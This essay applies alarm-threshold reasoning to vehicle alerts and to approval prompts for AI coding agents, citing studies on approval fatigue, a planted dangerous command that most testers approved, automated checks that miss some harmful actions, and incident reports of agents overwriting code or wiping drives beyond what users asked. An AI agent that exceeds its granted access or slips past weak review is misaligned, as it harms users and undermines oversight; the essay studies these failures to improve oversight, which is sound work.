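| 0.2 s | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |

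The delay worked like the on-delays that process plants use against fleeting alarms, but it used five sixths of the time available. The car covered about 60 feet in that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking hard could not prevent it, so the car sounded the alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown.

Unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, so there was a case for verifying the hazard first. A needless alert does far less harm, so the car could have alerted the operator immediately while it withheld the brakes. The designer should set a separate threshold and delay for each action, based on how much harm a mistake would do.

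An alert at 1.2 seconds would probably have come too late to prevent the crash. The changing classifications were an earlier sign of low confidence, and an alert based on them could have come 3 or 4 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But such an alert would often have been false if classifications changed often on ordinary drives, so Uber would have needed to measure the alert's PPV before relying on it.

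Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. After the crash, Uber made both available again and changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when a collision was unavoidable.

### An illustrative design for one uncertainty alert

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a Level 2 car steers itself on highways, and its driver may take both hands off the wheel but has to keep watching the road. The critical event is the car leaving its lane within 20 seconds if the driver doesn't step in, and the software estimates the chance of this once a second.

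The designer has 1,000 hours of recordings, or about 60,000 miles at 60 mph, which contain 100 failures. Some are real lane departures, and the others come from the designer's simulations of what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over. A 5-point deadband merges repeated threshold crossings into one episode. A failure counts as caught only if the alert comes at least 7 seconds before it, and the table omits later alerts.

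| Threshold | Alerts in 1,000 hours | True alerts | PPV | Average time between alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of failure | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 10 hours |
| 20% | 320 | 80 | 0.25 | about 3 hours |
| 5% | 1,500 | 90 | 0.06 | 40 minutes |

Leaving the lane at highway speed is so much worse than a needless glance that the cost rule alone would set the threshold at 5% or lower. But drivers who get 16 needless alerts for every true one may stop looking up or switch the system off. The designer therefore allows at most one alert every two hours, which rules out the 5% threshold.

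With a single threshold at 20%, drivers would have to answer more than 75% of the alerts to catch more failures than with a fully answered threshold at 50%. A PPV of 0.25 makes that doubtful, so the designer uses both thresholds and gives each its own response:

- At 20%, a soft chime and a spoken warning name the cause and the action, for example "Lane markings unclear. Watch the road."
- At 50%, a loud alarm says "Take the wheel." If the driver does not respond within 3 seconds, the car begins to slow down.

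The warning prompts a Level 2 driver to do something they should be doing anyway, so responding takes very little extra effort. Song and Wolfe cite a simulator study in which drivers trusted graded collision alerts more than single-stage ones and responded inappropriately to fewer unnecessary warnings. The messages give no percentage, because a driver has little time to interpret one. Wang and colleagues left confidence scores off their display for a similar reason. The owner's introduction to the car can explain that about one warning in four comes before a real problem.

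If drivers respond to 95% of the alarms, they catch 57 of the 60 failures that reach the alarm stage in time. Another 20 failures raise only a warning in time. If drivers are watching the road after half of those warnings, they catch 10 more, for a total of 67. But the warnings could also make drivers take the alarms less seriously. If the response rate to alarms fell from 95% to about 78%, that would cancel the benefit of the warnings, so the test has to measure this rate with and without warnings.

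The designer can improve the warnings further by looking at what caused the needless ones. Suppose that 160 of the 240 needless warnings had a cause the driver could see, such as roadwork or low sun, and 80 came from sensor noise. A filter that removes 60 of those 80, but also removes 2 true warnings, raises the PPV from 0.25 to 0.30 and reduces the share of needless warnings with no visible cause from a third to a ninth. Lees and Lee's results suggest that this reduction may matter more than the change in PPV.

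A one-second delay before the chime would be acceptable if stored failures show that it leaves the driver enough time. The alarm should have no delay. In 20 of the 100 failures, neither threshold triggers an alert in time, so the car should also show the lane it has detected and its planned path. An attentive driver can then spot an error that the score misses.

A test plan could have four steps:

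1. Run the thresholds on another 1,000 hours of recordings that played no part in choosing them. If they again catch 80 of 100 failures, the true hit rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. Repeat the calculation for a lower failure rate. If a software update halves the failures and nothing else changes, the PPV of the alarms falls from 0.60 to 0.43 and that of the warnings from 0.25 to 0.14.

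2. Compare six groups of drivers in a simulator. One group gets no alerts and one gets only the alarms. The other four also get warnings, with a PPV of either 0.25 or 0.50, and either with or without a stated cause. This would supply the comparison that earlier uncertainty experiments lack. Vary whether the first warning is true or false, since Weibull and colleagues found that an early false alert can slow the next response. End with a silent failure to see whether drivers have come to rely on the alerts.

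3. Measure how soon drivers look at the road, when they take control, how close the car comes to leaving its lane, and how well they respond to alarms after many needless warnings. Use these results to compare the designs, not to predict response rates on the road. A simulator session has to fit in perhaps 16 warnings an hour, about 50 times the rate in the example.

4. Run a road trial long enough for habits to form. In 200 hours of driving, or an hour a day for more than six months, one driver would get about 64 warnings and 20 alarms. With 50 drivers, that makes about 1,000 alarms, enough to compare responses in the first and last months. After each takeover, simulate what the car would have done without it, so that a successful response does not count as a false alert. Record how many drivers turn the warnings off, and set the limits for changing or removing the warnings before the trial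 begins.

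## Applying the methods to AI agents that ask for approval

An AI agent that asks for approval usually stops and waits, whereas a driver has only seconds to respond to an alert. The agent is a language model with tools for running commands, changing files or sending messages, and its supervisor is often the person who gave it the task. A late answer does little harm beyond delaying the work, but a careless approval is more dangerous because one click lets the agent do whatever it proposed.

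### Two triggers for a request

Most approval requests depend on the type of action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, a programming agent, originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. It did this regardless of how confident it was.

Whether an agent makes a low-confidence request depends on its own estimate of its uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the user's instructions leave open. A 0 means only one solution fits the instructions, and 0.5 means the agent would have to guess at least one of the user's preferences. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask for clarification.

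Claude Code also stops when it is unsure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary.

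The critical event for a permission prompt is an action that the supervisor would refuse if they understood its effects. For a low-confidence request, it is a gap or mistake that the supervisor's answer would fix. A rule that prompts for every command has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so its PPV equals the base rate. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, 999 of 1,000 prompts are unnecessary.

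### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company's earlier figure was 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex, but a supervisor who read every command carefully would also approve 97% if 97% of them were fine. To distinguish reflexive approval from careful review, we need to know what share of harmful commands people approve, which a log of approvals doesn't contain.

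The same product's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, so they are willing to say no. But users probably have opinions about the choices in a plan, and rejecting a plan may only mean that they want the work done another way. Few individual commands deserve a refusal, so the gap between 3% and 39% reflects how often users had something to object to as well as how closely they looked. The gap is still a reason for designers to ask for approval of the plan where they can, provided that the agent asks again if it departs from the plan.

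People's efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An audit of answered prompts would not show any of this, just as an alert log would not have shown the taped-over loudspeaker in air traffic control.

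Users who switch off the prompts may still supervise the agent. In Anthropic's earlier data, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Some of the interruptions were due to impatience, since 17% of them came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

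### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic also ran a direct test, hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the test was about approvals. The dangerous command never ran, even if they approved it.

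Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. An automated check, which Anthropic ran on the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). The published figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

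Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may be a cry-wolf effect, but the experiment can't establish that. Nearly all the prompts each tester saw were harmless, and there was no comparison group whose earlier prompts more often deserved a refusal. Learned distrust, habit, haste and failure to understand the command would all produce the same result.

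Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Someone who clicks quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been careless from the start. Unless the study randomized when each tester saw the command, differences between testers may explain part of the drop.

Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command, so fatigue that built up during the session can explain only a small part of the failure. The rest may come from existing habits, from not understanding the command, or from the setting. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer at work, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what people catch in their own work, though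 the true rate would have to be much higher to be reassuring.

A better experiment would randomly vary how many prompts come before the dangerous one and how many of those deserve a refusal. Testers would then explain what the dangerous command would have done. If they caught more dangerous commands after a run of justified prompts than after an equally long run of needless ones, distrust would be the likely cause of the misses. If they could not explain the command, showing fewer prompts would not be enough to prevent misses.

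Anthropic published the results to justify a product change. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans use the automated check by default instead of asking about each action. The programmer and writer Simon Willison accepted the case against constant approvals, but pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

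Its data from real sessions are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own mode, and a language model graded the harm. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the systems flag harmless sessions more often in one mode, the percentages will differ even when the agents do equal harm.

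### Approval fatigue in ordinary work

Approval fatigue occurs when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an agent has to both get the work done and oversee the agent. Every prompt interrupts the work for the sake of oversight. They suggest that organizations train people to recognize fatigue and rotate those who supervise. Rotation could suit a team that reviews requests all day, but it doesn't help someone who works alone with an agent.

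In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports from volunteers, who probably overstate their own care.

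The interviews suggest that several causes operate together. One practitioner noticed that the agent kept asking for similar permissions and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. Others paid less attention when the agent worked in an isolated environment, which is sensible because mistakes there do less harm. People also distinguish between requests, as the air traffic controllers did. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so for unexpected requests.

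Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approvals as a preference. If a tired supervisor approves a certain kind of command without checking it, and the tool learns to treat that kind as welcome, it will stop asking for approval and later commands of that kind will also go unchecked.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of agents that misused access to files, from overwritten source code to wiped drives. Weaknesses in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script, and even a supervisor who reads the prompt carefully can't see the danger.

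The reports can't show how often approval fails, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong or a supervisor stopped the harm. They do show that review was rarely the only problem. The model's mistakes contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding software contributed to those in 218.

### Asking about fewer actions

If a reviewer's attention runs out, an agent that asks for approval of every action may be less safe than one that asks about fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this idea. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20% reliability. With C set at 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum at request 65.

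Turan ran the model on 125 proposed actions, 83 of which called for approval or a block. With a capacity (C) of 25, sending all 125 to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through. The best policy sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72%. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulation shows that asking less can be safer if attention declines in this way, but it can't show the best rate for a real supervisor.

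For a rough calculation using human figures from the planted-command study, suppose a supervisor catches 17% of the harmful actions shown to them when requests are few and 5% when they are many. By the break-even rule for thresholds, asking less often then catches more harm as long as the remaining requests include more than 5/17, or about 29%, of the harmful actions, which many filters could achieve. But if the fall from 17% to 5% came from differences between testers, asking less often doesn't improve attention, and the filter only removes chances to catch harmful actions.

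The automated check in Claude Code is a filter of this kind, with two stages like the cargo screeners described earlier. Anthropic found that the fast first stage of an earlier version flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. When a slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions, the system blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the 52. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the PPV is about 0.01 after the first stage and 0.17 after both.

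Most of those alerts never reach a person. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, and the system alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Below those limits, a false alert makes the agent try again but requires nothing of the user. Even so, Anthropic says the check is arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

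*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared asking people to approve every action with asking them to approve only the actions a model escalated. The participants, who worked outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 was asked for approval on all 18, so the PPV was 0.39. Another group of 44 saw only the 10 escalated actions, including all 7 that overstepped, so the PPV was 0.70.

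The higher PPV did not make people block more of the unrequested actions. They blocked 60% without the filter and 54% with it, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. The filter reduced the total time from 142 seconds to about 120. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a supervisor would handle hundreds.

The participants may also have disagreed with the definition of a true alert. When asked about all 18 actions, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post about the trip. Users can be happy with an action that exceeds their instructions. Before calculating a PPV, the designer has to decide whether the critical event is an action outside the instructions or one the user would object to.

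A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw and stopped only about 40% overall. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Still, a settings page is unlikely to solve the problem if users set most rules to "ask".

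### Agents that ask when they are unsure

An agent that estimates its own chance of error can ask for approval only in doubtful cases. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold equivalent to the earlier F / (F + M) rule. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. An agent that overstates its accuracy by 10 points won't ask until its true chance of being right is below 65%.

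One study tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction with the help of a stated accuracy figure, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time varied widely, even between models from the same company. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Replacing one model with another could therefore turn an agent that seldom asks for approval into one that asks nearly all the time, even with the same instructions.

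When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, the models' escalation rates implied too much confidence in 66% of the cases tested. GPT-5-mini's share of right choices rose from 65% to 87% when the researchers told it the cost of an error and gave it more room to reason. A smaller model trained to work through the costs step by step made the right choice almost 100% of the time with the accuracy figure, but only about 84% of the time without it. Models can learn the cost calculation easily, but they still need a reliable estimate of their own accuracy.

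*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies a similar rule to an agent that hands difficult work to a stronger model rather than to a person. The agent updates its estimate of success as it works and hands the work over when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The paper leaves open whether the signals from current models are calibrated well enough for this to be worthwhile.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' questions were needed. They removed, contradicted or made vague three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could discover most of these gaps only after starting work. It could question a language model simulating a person, which supplied the missing information if the question was about a real gap and otherwise replied that it was irrelevant. The share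 of the agent's questions that were relevant is the PPV of its requests, and the share of gaps it asked about is the hit rate.

| Model | Database tasks: PPV | Database tasks: hit rate | Software tasks: PPV | Software tasks: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55% | 14% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 23% | 52% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 59% | 48% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 61% | 26% | 35% |

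The models tested, which newer ones have since replaced, did more damage by guessing silently than by asking too much. With all the information, they solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, the best solved 39%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, every model's questions score higher on database tasks than on software tasks. In software tasks, models can easily fill a gap with a guess based on how software normally works.

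A PPV around 0.5 is far better than that of a permission prompt, but every task in the test contained gaps. Assuming each useful question settled one gap, Claude Opus 4.6 asked roughly two useful and two needless questions per database task. If only one real task in ten had such gaps and the agent still asked two needless questions on every task, its PPV would be about 0.09. The simulated person also never got tired or annoyed, so we can't tell from the test what people do after a week of needless questions.

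Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding questions that were relevant and covered the missing information. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

### Putting the evidence in the request

A supervisor can check a request only if it shows what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent copied the raw invoices into the file several steps earlier.

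They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, user's original limits and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

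People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe and they had only 12 to judge. Neither a low PPV nor a long session can explain this, so poor information alone can make approval fail, at least in cases like these. People decided faster with the last display than with the full log. They also approved fewer unsafe requests, but that difference could be due to chance.

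The better display took about 17 seconds longer per prompt than the short description. That adds almost an hour a day at 200 prompts, which few people would accept, but only a little over two minutes at eight. Removing needless prompts therefore makes it practical to show proper evidence with the rest.

When changes can be undone, the supervisor can check the result instead of the proposal. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command did and reverse its own mistakes. It asks permission only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with an ordinary file system and needed fewer answers from the user. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and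 reversed the harm. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate layer, where the user could still reject them.

Few actions seem to need approval in advance on these grounds. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because a language model made it without access to the surrounding systems.

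### An illustrative design for one agent's requests

All the figures in this example are invented. An online shop has an agent that answers customers, edits product pages and issues refunds. Each week it takes 400 actions that change something, and the owner would refuse 10 of them if she understood them. The agent asks her to approve all 400, so the PPV is 0.025. Answering the prompts at 16 seconds each takes her 107 minutes a week. She stops one or two bad actions a week if she catches 17% of them, or one every two weeks if she catches 5%.

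The designer first removes the prompts for actions that are easy to undo. Of the 400 prompts, 300 are for edits to product pages and draft replies, and these include 4 of the 10 bad actions. The agent makes these changes in a separate copy, and the owner reviews a summary once a day before anything goes public. She may skim the summary too, so it should list unusual changes first.

The other 100 actions are refunds and messages that go out at once. Six are bad. The designer has a calibrated score for them from several months of records:

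| Estimated chance of error | Actions per week | Bad actions | PPV if the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 2% to 20% | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Under 2% | 70 | 1 | 0.01 |

A check takes the owner a minute and a typical mistake takes an hour to fix, so a check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1/60, or 1.7%. The agent therefore asks about the first two groups, which produces 30 requests a week with a PPV of 0.17 and takes her half an hour. If she stops three quarters of the bad actions she sees, about the proportion Hossain's volunteers managed with the best display, she stops nearly four of the five. Even if she stops only half, she stops more than she caught with 400 prompts.

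The agent needs to act differently for the two groups, which justifies two stages. At 20% or more, the agent stops the task, because later steps would build on a likely mistake. Between 2% and 20%, it puts the action in a queue that the owner reviews twice a day and continues with other work.

The agent still needs a few prompts that depend on the type of action, because the confidence score estimates how likely a mistake is but not how bad it would be. Suppose that a wrong refund above $2,000 costs as much as 50 hours of work. A one-minute check is then worthwhile at any chance of error above 1 in 3,000, so the agent should ask about every such refund, whatever its confidence score. Nearly all of these prompts will be needless, but there are only two a week, and the owner has to type in the amount, which makes it harder to approve one by reflex.

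Each request gives the exact action, the reason for doubt and the evidence. For example, a request might read "Refund $180 for order 4127? The customer reports one broken item, but the order contains two," with the customer's message and the order shown beside it. The owner can refuse only this refund or tell the agent to stop trying to settle the complaint. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests and then watched the agent continue in another way, without knowing whether it was still working within the limits.

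Before launch, the designer tests the score on fresh actions, including a sample of low-scoring ones. After launch, the designer can send harmless test requests at random times to check whether the owner still reads approval requests. Distinguishing a catch rate of 17% from one of 5% takes about 100 test requests in each condition, so the agent's vendor would have to pool results from many customers.
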